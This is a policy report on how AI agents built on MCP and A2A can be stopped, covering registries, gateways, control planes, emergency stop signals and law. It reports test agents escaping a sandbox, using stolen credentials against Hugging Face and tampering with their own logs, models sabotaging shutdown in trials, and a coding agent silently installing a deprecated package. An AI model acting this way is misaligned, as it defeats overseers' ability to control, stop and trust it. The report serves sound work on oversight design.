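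Revoking a certificate only works if the visitor's browser checks for the revocation and refuses the connection. For years, many browsers checked with the certificate authority's server but connected anyway if they got no answer. An attacker who controlled the network could therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu et al., 2015) found that 8% of the certificates in use on websites had been revoked. It also found that many desktop browsers often didn't check for revocation, and that none of the mobile browsers tested did.

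Browser makers understandably worried that if a browser refused to connect whenever an authority's server was down, one fault could make thousands of healthy websites unreachable, and users would blame the browser. They have since moved towards having the browser download lists of revoked certificates in advance, so it needn't check with the authority when it connects. The industry is also shortening the maximum life of certificates, which fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. The expiring permissions proposed for agents are the same remedy, which the industry adopted after long experience of revocation messages that didn't work.

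A stop rule for agents would have to require the vendor to withdraw the agent's authority on time and the payment provider to refuse a charge when it can't confirm that the authority still holds. If the provider allows charges when it can't complete the check, a network fault at the wrong moment will let a stopped agent make a charge.

### Who could refuse an agent?

In both precedents, a party that implementers couldn't do without penalized those who broke the rules. The Kubernetes foundation denied them use of the Kubernetes name, and browser makers stopped trusting their certificates. The web's rules protected visitors poorly where browsers accepted certificates despite failed revocation checks. A rule requiring agents to stop needs an enforcer that vendors similarly depend on.

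The companies behind popular AI assistants have a way to make MCP servers comply. A business that wants an assistant's users to reach its tools needs the assistant to connect to its server, and the assistant's maker could require the server to pass a stop test first. This requirement would not cover much of the booking, however, because the payment tool deals with the vendor's agent and may never connect to a consumer assistant.

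Cloud providers are better placed to reach the agents themselves. AWS already requires A2A agents on its Bedrock AgentCore service to be packaged for a particular type of processor and to accept messages at a fixed path. It could also require a working stop function. Because AWS runs the computers, it could kill the process of an agent that failed to respond to a stop request. A vendor that disliked the requirement could move to another provider, so several large providers would have to adopt it. AWS, Google and Microsoft all have seats on A2A's steering committee and could agree on a shared requirement there.

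Payment networks have the most direct control over the deposit. Card companies already use contracts to make merchants follow a common security standard, PCI DSS, and a merchant that can't take cards loses much of its business. Card companies could also require every charge started by an agent to identify the job it belongs to. A payment provider needs that information to refuse charges for a stopped job. This requirement wouldn't prevent an agent from making free hotel reservations, sending emails or deleting files.

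Government buyers could set conditions for their own suppliers, as they do for cryptography. Registries and gateways can also refuse noncompliant agents, but how well this works depends on how easily agents can bypass them.

Whoever takes on the role will have to limit how much refusal disrupts customers. When Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates, it continued to trust those issued before the cut-off date, which gave websites time to find another supplier. A cloud provider could likewise apply a stop test to new agents first and give existing ones a deadline. Blocking every untested agent on the same day would interrupt thousands of legitimate jobs, and the provider would probably have to reverse the decision.

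## Can registries and gateways stop agents that do not stop themselves?

Removing an agent or a tool server from a registry makes it harder to find but stops almost nothing that is already running. A gateway can block an agent's calls whether or not the agent cooperates, but it can't affect traffic that doesn't pass through it. In the booking example, the most useful gateway would belong to the vendor, whose own agent may be the one ignoring the cancellation.

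### Who runs the registries

The official MCP Registry is a public list of MCP servers that opened as a preview in September 2025. One of MCP's working groups runs it, with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the server directory PulseMCP. The registry holds descriptions of servers, not their code, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. An entry gives the server's name and either its web address or the package to install. The package is stored in a separate registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.

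To list a server, a publisher has to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name. The server or its package must also be publicly available, so companies with private servers have to keep their own registries. The maintainers leave code scanning to the package registries and to aggregators, which are marketplaces and catalogues that copy the registry's data and present it to users.

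*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, published by Model Context Protocol, sets narrow grounds for removal. The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all, but they keep servers that are merely buggy or have security vulnerabilities. A payment tool that kept charging cards after a cancellation would probably count as buggy and stay listed. Anyone can report a server through GitHub, though the policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

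Company-run lists can be stricter. Anthropic requires the servers in its own directory to meet its quality and security standards, and its terms let it remove a server at any time for any reason. The software company Stacklok admits only open-source servers to its ToolHive registry, and its *Registry criteria* also cover proof of where the code came from and fixed versions of the packages it depends on. Either company could require a working stop function without asking MCP's maintainers.

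A2A has no official registry, only separate public and internal ones. AGNTCY is a Linux Foundation project that Cisco started. Its agent directory is spread over servers run by different organisations, so it is hard for any one operator to remove an agent from the whole directory.

### What happens after a delisting

If the registry's maintainers discover malware in the payment provider's MCP server, they set the status of its entry to "deleted". The entry stays readable through the registry's API, except in extreme cases, such as when its own text is unlawful. The "deleted" status therefore has an effect only if other software acts on it.

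Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* expects aggregators to copy the registry about once an hour and keep the data in their own stores. It recommends that they update each server's status, but lets them decide whether to drop deleted servers. A marketplace that copied the registry just before a server was deleted would keep offering it for almost an hour. A company registry that copies the marketplace every hour could keep offering it for almost an hour more.

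A member of the team behind NuGet, Microsoft's package registry, raised this problem before the launch in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*. They were concerned that one slow aggregator could delay an urgent removal and the central registry could do nothing about it. The reply was that deleting malicious code is mainly a job for the package registries, because they host it, but that the MCP Registry probably needed some central means of removal and that the project had no long-term resources to operate one.

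Once the copies have updated, new lookups fail, and a developer who searches the marketplace for a payment tool no longer finds this one. The vendor's agent is unaffected because it has the payment server's address in its settings and doesn't look it up before each deposit. The payment server doesn't check its own listing before it answers, either. A charge in progress also continues, because delisting sends no message to the server or its clients.

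Servers that run on the user's own computer are harder for registries and gateways to stop. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that AI assistants on a workstation at the security company Corelight started one MCP server 162 times in a week, mostly from a copy already on the disk. Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once, from a fixed list of packages, and switching off update checks. Over two weeks the assistants started them 457 times, and the installed packages never changed. Freezing is a good defence against a hijacked update, but it would also let a withdrawn server keep running, because nothing would check at start-up whether the server was still listed.

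A model's training data can also include package names that their publishers have abandoned. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs into sessions where coding agents installed or suggested deprecated MCP servers. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appears to have taken the name from training data. In one session, the agent checked the package on npm, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

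According to the same research, these packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. Their owners may be unable to withdraw them, because npm allows this only if a package had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and meets other conditions. One of the deprecated servers had 185,239. Npm's staff can still take down malware, but a server that is only unsafe, or only fails to stop, may stay available for years.

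Delisting is even less effective for A2A. The vendor publishes its agent card at a fixed address on its own domain, so a client that knows the domain can fetch the card without consulting any registry. Only the vendor, or a company that provides its website or domain name, can take the card down, and even then a client that has saved the card still has the agent's network address. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed cards, which let clients verify who published a card but not whether any registry still lists the agent.

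### Tying a listing to a credential

Delisting an agent would be more effective if the agent needed its listing to work. The registry could issue every listed agent a signed credential, and the payment provider could require it with each charge. The registry would then delist the vendor's agent by revoking its credential, and the agent's next charge would fail even though it still had the right address.

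*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that each agent should be registered under the person or company legally responsible for it, and that organisations should admit only registered agents. Such a registry would have to be better maintained than today's public lists. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that the company OX Security studied more than 15,000 MCP servers and found that over 2% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere.

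As with web certificates, revocation works only if the receiving side checks the credential and refuses the request when it gets no answer. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how long the receiving side relies on its last check. Körbächer (2026) points out in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that if a server reuses each result for 60 seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to that long. A list that is an hour out of date would allow 360,000 calls at the rate of 100 a second that Parakhin used. Credentials that expire unless renewed would set a similar limit without a live check.

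The credential would identify the vendor's agent, not the individual booking, so revoking it would halt every customer's trip. That is reasonable for malware but not for one cancelled meeting. Revoking the credential would also have no effect on the third company if it accepted agents without one, and hotels often take reservations without payment.

### How a gateway sits in the path

A company sets up its agents to send their calls through a gateway, so the gateway doesn't rely on anyone else to consult a list. AAIF hosts two open-source gateways, agentgateway and Agent Router.

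agentgateway began in March 2025 and joined AAIF in June 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure*, it handles MCP, A2A and calls to AI models. An operator can set which tools each client may use and change the configuration without taking the gateway offline, so a new block needn't interrupt other agents.

Agent Router grew out of work by Bloomberg and the software company Tetrate, and it joined in September 2026 under its new name. Hughberg and Barrera (2026) explain in *Agent Router* that an agent logs in only to the gateway, which holds the keys for the AI model providers. The gateway also combines tools from many MCP servers into one catalogue. It filters that catalogue by the agent's identity when the agent asks for the list and again when it calls a tool. The second check matters for stopping agents because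 an agent may have found the payment tool before the operator blocked it.

A gateway can also halt an agent by controlling its requests to a model. Hughberg and Barrera note that a single task may take a few requests or two hundred. If the gateway refuses them, an agent that relies on the model for decisions can't choose its next step. Tools the agent has already started will keep running, as will any ordinary code that doesn't need the model.

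For tool calls, gateways can use the headers that the July 2026 version of MCP added. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) defines `Mcp-Method` for the method and `Mcp-Name` for the name of the tool. Both headers are sent inside the encrypted connection, so only a gateway that the client connects to can read them.

For long jobs, the Model Context Protocol Tasks extension puts the task's ID in `Mcp-Name` whenever a client checks, updates or cancels the task. A gateway can therefore tell a new tool call from a cancellation and see which task is being cancelled. It could refuse every new `tools/call` from an agent but allow `tasks/cancel` and `tasks/get`, so the agent could still cancel its outstanding tasks and find out how they ended.

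These headers identify the task but not the booking it belongs to. When a server turns a payment into a task, it returns the new ID in the body of its reply, so a gateway has to read that reply to connect the task with the original call. Under the same rules, a server can mark a tool parameter that clients must then copy into a header. If the payment provider added a job number to its payment tool and marked it this way, a gateway could refuse every charge for the cancelled booking and let other customers' charges through.

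A faulty or malicious client might get a payment past the gateway by labeling it as a search. MCP therefore requires a server that reads a request's body to reject the request if the headers don't match. Older versions have no such check, and Körbächer warns that a client using the November 2025 version can get past rules that rely on unvalidated headers. The specification recommends that gateways enforcing such rules reject traffic that uses older versions. Operators also have to decode header values containing non-ASCII characters, or a rule that names São Paulo will silently fail to match.

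None of this applies to an MCP server on the same machine as the agent, because the two programs exchange messages directly, without going through a network gateway. The headers are specific to MCP, so a gateway that controls delegation has to parse A2A messages, as agentgateway does.

### What a gateway can and cannot stop

A gateway has three ways to intervene, and each leaves something running.

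| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing calls | New tool calls, delegations and model calls through the gateway | Calls that the gateway has already forwarded |
| Dropping a connection | An ordinary MCP request over HTTP, if the server follows the recommendation to stop | An MCP or A2A task, which doesn't depend on the connection |
| Withdrawing credentials | Access by any route, if the agent has no other keys | Calls that a service accepts on the strength of an earlier check |

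Dropping a connection is the riskiest of these for a payment, because the vendor may not learn whether the charge went through, and its agent may send the payment again. The gateway must be able to refuse the second attempt.

Refusing a call can also change what the agent does next. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), NVIDIA lists a blocked action among the things that can lead an agent to stray from its task. An agent that can't reach one payment tool might look for another. In a more extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped a restricted environment, used software flaws and stolen credentials, and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*.

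A company that wants to rely on its gateway therefore has to block any network connection from the agent that doesn't go to the gateway, and the agent should hold no keys that work elsewhere. Tools on the same machine need the same restrictions. On Corelight's workstation, MCP servers connected to 11 management systems, one of which was the firewall, more than 1,600 times in a single week. A gateway that monitored only the assistants' calls to remote tools would have missed these connections.

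In the booking example, the result depends on whose gateway acts. The table covers the case where the user cancels while the vendor's agent is still working, each gateway can recognise traffic for this booking, and no agent cooperates.

| Part of the booking | Delisting the vendor's agent | Gateway at the user's company | Gateway at the vendor | Gateway at the payment provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
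| New requests from the planning agent to the vendor | Continue | **Stop** | **Stop** | Continue |
| The vendor's agent | Continues | Continues | **Stops choosing new steps**, if its model calls pass through the gateway | Continues |
| A deposit that the agent hasn't yet requested | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | **Stops** | **Stops** |
| A deposit already submitted | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
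| A hotel task not yet delegated | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | **Stops** | Goes ahead |
| A hotel task that the third company has accepted | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Delisting stops none of the six. The user's own gateway stops only the planning agent's further requests, which were not the problem. The vendor's gateway stops the most, but only if the vendor is willing to use it. If the vendor's agent is ignoring cancellations because the vendor doesn't care about them, only the payment provider's gateway can still prevent the deposit.

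The vendor has to cancel the hotel task in the last row, because the third company accepted it from the vendor's agent. If the vendor has already killed that agent, the vendor's gateway might still be able to send the cancellations, provided it had recorded the IDs of all delegated tasks and had credentials the third company accepted. A2A would still allow the third company's agent to decline them.

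### Control planes that advertise a stop

Some companies sell or give away control planes, which let an operator register, watch and restrict many agents from one place. When Microsoft announced its Agent 365 control plane in November 2025, it said it could quarantine unapproved agents, hiding them from users and keeping them from connecting to other agents and company systems.

The NVIDIA (2026) Open Agent Safety Platform, released on 28 September, includes software called OpenShell that runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to files, networks and other programs. NVIDIA says OpenShell denies access by default and enforces its rules outside the agent's process, where the model's output can't influence them. A supervisor program inspects outgoing requests and can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The controls stay in place when the agent launches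 sub-agents, so they also cover sub-agents that outlive their supervising agent, provided those sub-agents run inside the same sandbox.

The hardware part, Sentry, is the design mentioned earlier that can quarantine an agent from outside its host computer. In one of NVIDIA's data-centre designs, it runs on a separate processor between the agent and its AI model, so it could cut the agent off from the model even if someone had compromised the host. Sentry is optional and needs supported hardware.

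NVIDIA has tested part of this. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes twelve sessions, totaling nine hours, in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about the permissions the agents proposed and wrongly approved one. OpenShell rejected the faulty policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This is encouraging evidence that a fixed check can catch a mistake by an AI reviewer. But NVIDIA ran the test itself and did not measure how quickly Sentry could stop an agent that was already acting.

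The vendor could use all of this to stop its own agent. This would not help with the hotel task, because the third company's agent runs on that company's own computers. NVIDIA says more than 100 organisations are working with the platform's technologies, but each would control only the agents it hosts.

A company that relies on another company's control plane may also lose the stop function. Google Cloud's API Registry used to let customers enable and disable MCP servers. The *Cloud API Registry release notes* set the end of that support for 30 July 2026, which gave customers whose emergency procedures used the feature three months from the first deprecation notice to replace it.

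### A single point of failure, and of private power

A registry or gateway that can stop every agent can also stop them all by accident. If a company's gateway blocks traffic when its own checks stop working, one fault halts all the company's agents, but if it lets traffic through, the same fault releases the agents it was holding back. Gateways are also attractive targets for attackers. Agent Router keeps the keys for many model providers in one place, which makes them easy to withdraw but also worth stealing. Körbächer describes another risk, in which a gateway stores a tampered tool description and passes it to every client until the stored copy expires. Models act on those descriptions, so one false entry could misdirect many agents.

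The MCP Registry avoids some of this because aggregators keep their own copies of its listings, so an outage does little harm even though the registry doesn't guarantee uptime. The copies also delay the effect of a delisting. If the registry issued credentials that services checked on every call, it could cut off a dangerous agent within a minute, but a registry failure could cut off every agent just as quickly. The longer a service relies on its last check, the better it tolerates outages, but the longer a revoked agent can keep using it.

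A company could also use the power to stop agents for commercial advantage. Anthropic sells an assistant that competes with other companies' products, and its directory terms let it remove a server without showing that the server did any harm. For now, a removed server can still reach customers in other ways, but if agents needed a listing to make payments, removal could close a business. The official registry is a better model because it publishes its grounds for removal and lets the publisher appeal, although the project that made the decision also hears the appeal. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry with a role for government. This would move the decision from competitors to the state, but the paper leaves open how the registry would be governed.

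Defenders of gateways can reply that not everyone has to use the same one. A mistaken block at the vendor affects only the vendor's agents. Because both AAIF gateways are open source, a company can run its own without asking permission. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) reports that five companies share Agent Router's nine maintainer seats and none has a majority. That protects users from one company changing the software on its own, but whoever operates each gateway still sets the rules on who gets blocked.

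This answers the worry about private power well, but it is weaker on reliability, because a booking that crosses three companies needs all three gateways to be working. Suppose each gateway is available 99.9% of the time, blocks everything when it fails, and fails independently of the others. One gateway would be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, but a booking that needs all three would be blocked for about 2.2 hours. Separate gateways may also share a flaw if they run the same software, and a cloud provider that operates gateways for thousands of customers restores much of the original concentration.

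Dividing control among many operators also means that each can stop only its own agents. The vendor can block its agent's next payment, and the third company can block its agent's next reservation, but stopping all the agents would require every operator to act on the same order.

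## Could one emergency stop work across the whole ecosystem?

The most ambitious proposal for stopping agents is a single authorised signal that halts a whole class of them at every company that runs them. If a fault made a popular booking agent pay the same deposit repeatedly, the signal would stop every copy. Neither MCP nor A2A has such a signal. US stock markets have a similar one, but it depends on conditions that agents don't meet. Two events in the summer of 2026 showed that stopping just one company's AI systems can take hours or days.

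### What the signal would need

Someone has to decide in advance what evidence would trigger the stop. Suppose an automated monitor checks the ecosystem once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the monitor would have about a 41% chance of halting everything by mistake in that time. Requiring two independent monitors to agree would make a false alarm very unlikely, but if each catches 90% of real emergencies, both would catch only 81% of them.

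Some person or body must also have the authority to order a stop. The people who first notice a danger often can't judge what a shutdown would do elsewhere. *The Law of Stop* describes how California divided these roles after a 2012 refinery fire. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. For agents, any affected company could report an emergency, and a small group could decide whether to order a stop. Howlett's draft would limit each authority to its own jurisdiction, so a stop across borders would need several authorities to act together.

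Every company that receives the order must be able to authenticate it. A single signing key would be dangerous, because a thief could use it to halt everything and its owner might be asleep during a real emergency. Instead, five organisations could each hold a key, with three signatures required. If each organisation has a 90% chance of responding in time, the group can issue an order about 99% of the time. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any one key, the chance of stealing at least three is about one in 100,000. Both figures assume that each organisation's response or theft is independent of the others, which would be false if all five kept their keys in the same software.

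The order must then reach everyone who has to obey it. MCP and A2A carry messages only between parties that already deal with each other, and nobody has a list of all the companies that run agents. The authority could publish signed orders at a fixed web address for operators to check every minute, but operators who didn't know the address would miss them.

The software around the AI model should carry out an emergency stop order, because the model itself may not. *The Law of Stop* cites more than 100,000 trials that Schlatter and colleagues ran on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The trials were artificial and don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are a good reason not to rely on telling the model to stop.

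The order's scope has to depend on something each receiver can check. A2A agent cards have no standard field for the model, so if the order covered "every agent that uses this model" and a vendor ignored it, the vendor's customers couldn't tell whether it had applied to the vendor's agent.

Finally, the authority needs a plan for restarting. Thousands of agents resuming at once could overload the services they call. Some might repeat actions they had already taken, a fault that Khan found in public incident reports. Operators would have to restart agents gradually and check what each one had done before it stopped.

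### How stock markets do it

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. A fall in the S&P 500 share index from its previous close now triggers them, and *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, lists thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%. Crossing either of the first two before 3:25 p.m. stops all trading for 15 minutes, and crossing the third stops it for the rest of the day. The index crossed the first threshold on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time.

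The halt covers every share on US exchanges, all stock options and certain index products on futures exchanges, according to *5 things you should know about*, an explainer from the trading firm Optiver. *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, contrasts these halts with the more limited pauses in a single stock. Each exchange stops its own trading, and the halt message goes out over data feeds that exchanges and brokers already use. The exchanges also rehearse the procedure with their members.

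The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires each firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A companion regulation requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders without the member's help, for example after a regulator has suspended the member.

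The US market access rule of 2010 puts more weight on prevention. Brokers must block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes before they reach an exchange. The rule doesn't require a button that cancels all orders, although many exchanges offer one. The broker Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 shows why both measures are useful. Its faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Its staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

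FIX, a messaging standard that much of the securities industry shares, includes an Order Mass Cancel Request. With this one message, a firm can ask an exchange to cancel all its open orders, or only those for a particular security or market segment. The exchange reports whether it accepted the request and can include the number of orders affected. A2A's CancelTask covers only one task at a time. A similar mass-cancel message would be a useful addition, because a customer could use it to cancel all its tasks with one vendor without a central authority.

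Markets meet the requirements for an emergency stop much better than agents do.

| What a stop needs | US stock trading | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public index and fixed thresholds | No agreed measure of danger |
| Authority | Exchange rules approved in advance by one regulator | Many companies and governments, with no common rule |
| Authentication | Secure connections between known firms | No common key for stop orders |
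| Channel | Shared data feeds | No broadcast message and no full list of operators |
| Scope | All listed shares | No reliable label for an agent's model or type of work |
| Restart | A set time, with an auction to reopen each share | Each company decides for itself |

These advantages come mostly from control over who may trade. There are few exchanges, and only licensed members can trade on them directly, so other firms must go through a member broker. By contrast, anyone can publish an A2A agent card or run an MCP server. Pausing a share order is also fairly safe because the buyer and seller keep what they had, but an agent paused partway through a task may have cancelled one hotel room without booking another.

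The US example is unusual even in finance. India and South Korea also halt their stock markets when an index falls far enough, so Optiver goes too far in saying that nothing of the sort exists in Europe or Asia Pacific. But Europe, with its many exchanges and national regulators, has no single halt. Under EU rules, an exchange that is important for trading in a security must notify its regulator when it halts that security, so that the authorities can decide whether other venues should halt too. Agents run by different companies in different countries are closer to the European situation, so a duty to notify may be a more realistic first step for them than a common halt.

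### June 2026: an order too narrow to carry out

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models for all users. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies contacted officials on 11 and 12 June.

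An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., roughly nine hours after the call and four and a half hours after the written order.

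Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. An order about some users therefore interrupted access for everyone using Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost it too. Anthropic's other models kept working. An agent that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it partway through a job, but would have carried on if its developer had arranged for another model to take over. Withdrawing a model is therefore an unreliable way to stop the agents built on it.

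The two sides also disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the release seriously enough and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. If the two sides had agreed on a trigger beforehand, they might still have argued, but they would have had something to measure.

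Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much capability the method adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The scale could help decide when to withdraw a model, but it wouldn't apply to a booking agent that pays deposits twice, because that failure doesn't involve bypassing a safeguard.

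The restart took longer than the stop. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the episode, argues that people should work out how to take down a model before they have to, because a government may otherwise force them to do it haphazardly and destructively. The four and a half hours and the worldwide withdrawal support that argument.

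### July 2026: a stop without a known source

In July, a company other than OpenAI stopped the agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity test. About 700 of these agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, according to an analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the activity and that it then revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the agents.

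OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents still active on its systems. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July, and stolen credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the intrusion ended.

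Hugging Face had stopped the activity only on its own computers. The agents' test kept running until OpenAI investigated the alert and shut the test down. On 27 June, an earlier alert had led staff to the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Even with full control of the computers, OpenAI needed several more days to finish the shutdown. By 23 July its teams had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more copy that was receiving little traffic. If one company can overlook a copy of its own model for six days, an order to stop every agent that uses a given model would miss many more across thousands of companies. Operators would need an up-to-date inventory of what they run for such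 an order to work.

The stop also interrupted other work. OpenAI at first cut off all outbound network access from that research environment, and it stopped training the main model involved and others derived from it. OpenAI (2026) accepted that its stricter controls would slow research. In late August it was still pausing some work and delaying the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's customer products kept running.

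A shared emergency signal would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the company couldn't have said which agents to stop. The agents were using other people's credentials, so a registry of agent identities might not have exposed them either. Hugging Face's investigation did turn up one clue, the address of an OpenAI server. With a directory of round-the-clock incident contacts, Hugging Face could have asked other companies whether they recognised the address, which might have shortened the week considerably.

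The case also shows why a trigger shouldn't depend on the agents' own records. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A monitor that relied on those logs could have missed a real emergency.

### False alarms and hostile stops

Some systems become dangerous when they stop suddenly. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set sequence. Ordering every agent to stop at once would make such a sequence impossible, so many agents would stop between linked steps.

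A general halt would also disable agents that people were using to deal with the emergency. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion and finished in hours what would usually take days. It had faced a smaller version of this problem when the safety filters on the commercial models it first tried couldn't distinguish its investigators from attackers and blocked their requests. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own computers. An attacker can do the same, and no developer can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. A halt enforced through the main AI companies might therefore stop more defenders than attackers.

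People may also rush to act before a halt they expect. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days. On the fourth day, trading ended for the day in under half an hour, and the regulator concluded that the circuit breakers had encouraged investors to sell before the market shut. Companies that expected an emergency stop could likewise tell their agents to rush through payments or bookings, adding to the load on services already in trouble.

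Attackers would have good reasons to trigger the stop themselves. They could demand money not to trigger it, or use it to switch off a company's security agents before breaking in. *The Law of Stop* describes malware found in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The malware could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely, and investigators discovered it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown. Requiring three signatures would protect against a stolen key, but an attacker could still trick the real keyholders into signing the order by faking evidence of an emergency.

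A properly signed order can also be an abuse of power, or appear to be one. The June order came from one government but cut off users around the world. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports an international backlash. Other governments would be unlikely to accept a global stop that only Washington could use. If every government had a key that could trigger the stop without the others' approval, any of them could halt foreign companies' agents during a trade dispute.

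To limit the damage from a false order, each order could lapse after a short time, as the shorter market halts do after 15 minutes, unless the keyholders renewed it. Even after an order lapsed, operators of agents with a real fault would have to confirm a repair before restarting them.

### Narrower stops

A stop could cover just one model, credential, type of task or sector. A narrower stop interrupts less legitimate work, and the people who have to carry it out are easier to identify.

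| Stop by | Who could carry it out | When it would help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's developer and the cloud companies that offer it | A flaw in one model | Downloaded copies, and agents that switch to another model |
| Credential | The issuer and the services that accept it | A stolen key or a faulty agent | Agents that hold other keys |
| Type of task | The services that perform it, such as payment providers | One kind of action has become dangerous | Actions that carry the wrong label |
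| Sector | Licensed firms and their regulator | A threat to one industry, such as banking | Agents run by companies outside the sector |

If a fault made the booking agent pay deposits repeatedly, payment providers could refuse deposits made with that agent's credentials. The agent could keep searching, and every other company could keep making payments. In July, Hugging Face ended the intrusion partly by revoking credentials, although it didn't know who was behind it. Stopping every agent that used the same model would have been too broad in both cases, because most of them would have been working properly.

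Banking is a sensible sector to start with because its firms have licences, known contacts and a regulator. A bank could refuse transfers requested by agents while still accepting those customers make themselves. But an agent using a customer's password looks much like the customer, so agents would first need their own credentials for the bank to tell the two apart.

A broad stop could later develop from these narrower ones, since even the US market halt consists of separate exchanges each stopping their own trading under a common rule. Companies that already have contracts with each other could agree on a standard stop order that names a credential, a model version or a type of task, and on who may send it. They could carry it out at their gateways and rehearse it on test agents. In a wider emergency, the authority could then send these companies many narrow orders at once.

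## What does the law require, and can it reach the protocols?

No law in force in December 2026 requires MCP or A2A to support a stop that agents must obey. A few laws require companies to keep some means of stopping certain AI systems, or let officials order a suspension. These laws apply to the companies that build, supply or use those systems, not to the projects that write the protocols. Governments could still indirectly make a protocol's stop rule compulsory through technical standards, regulations, purchasing contracts or negligence law.

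### Europe's stop button

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to build this in. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to assign someone to oversee it. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

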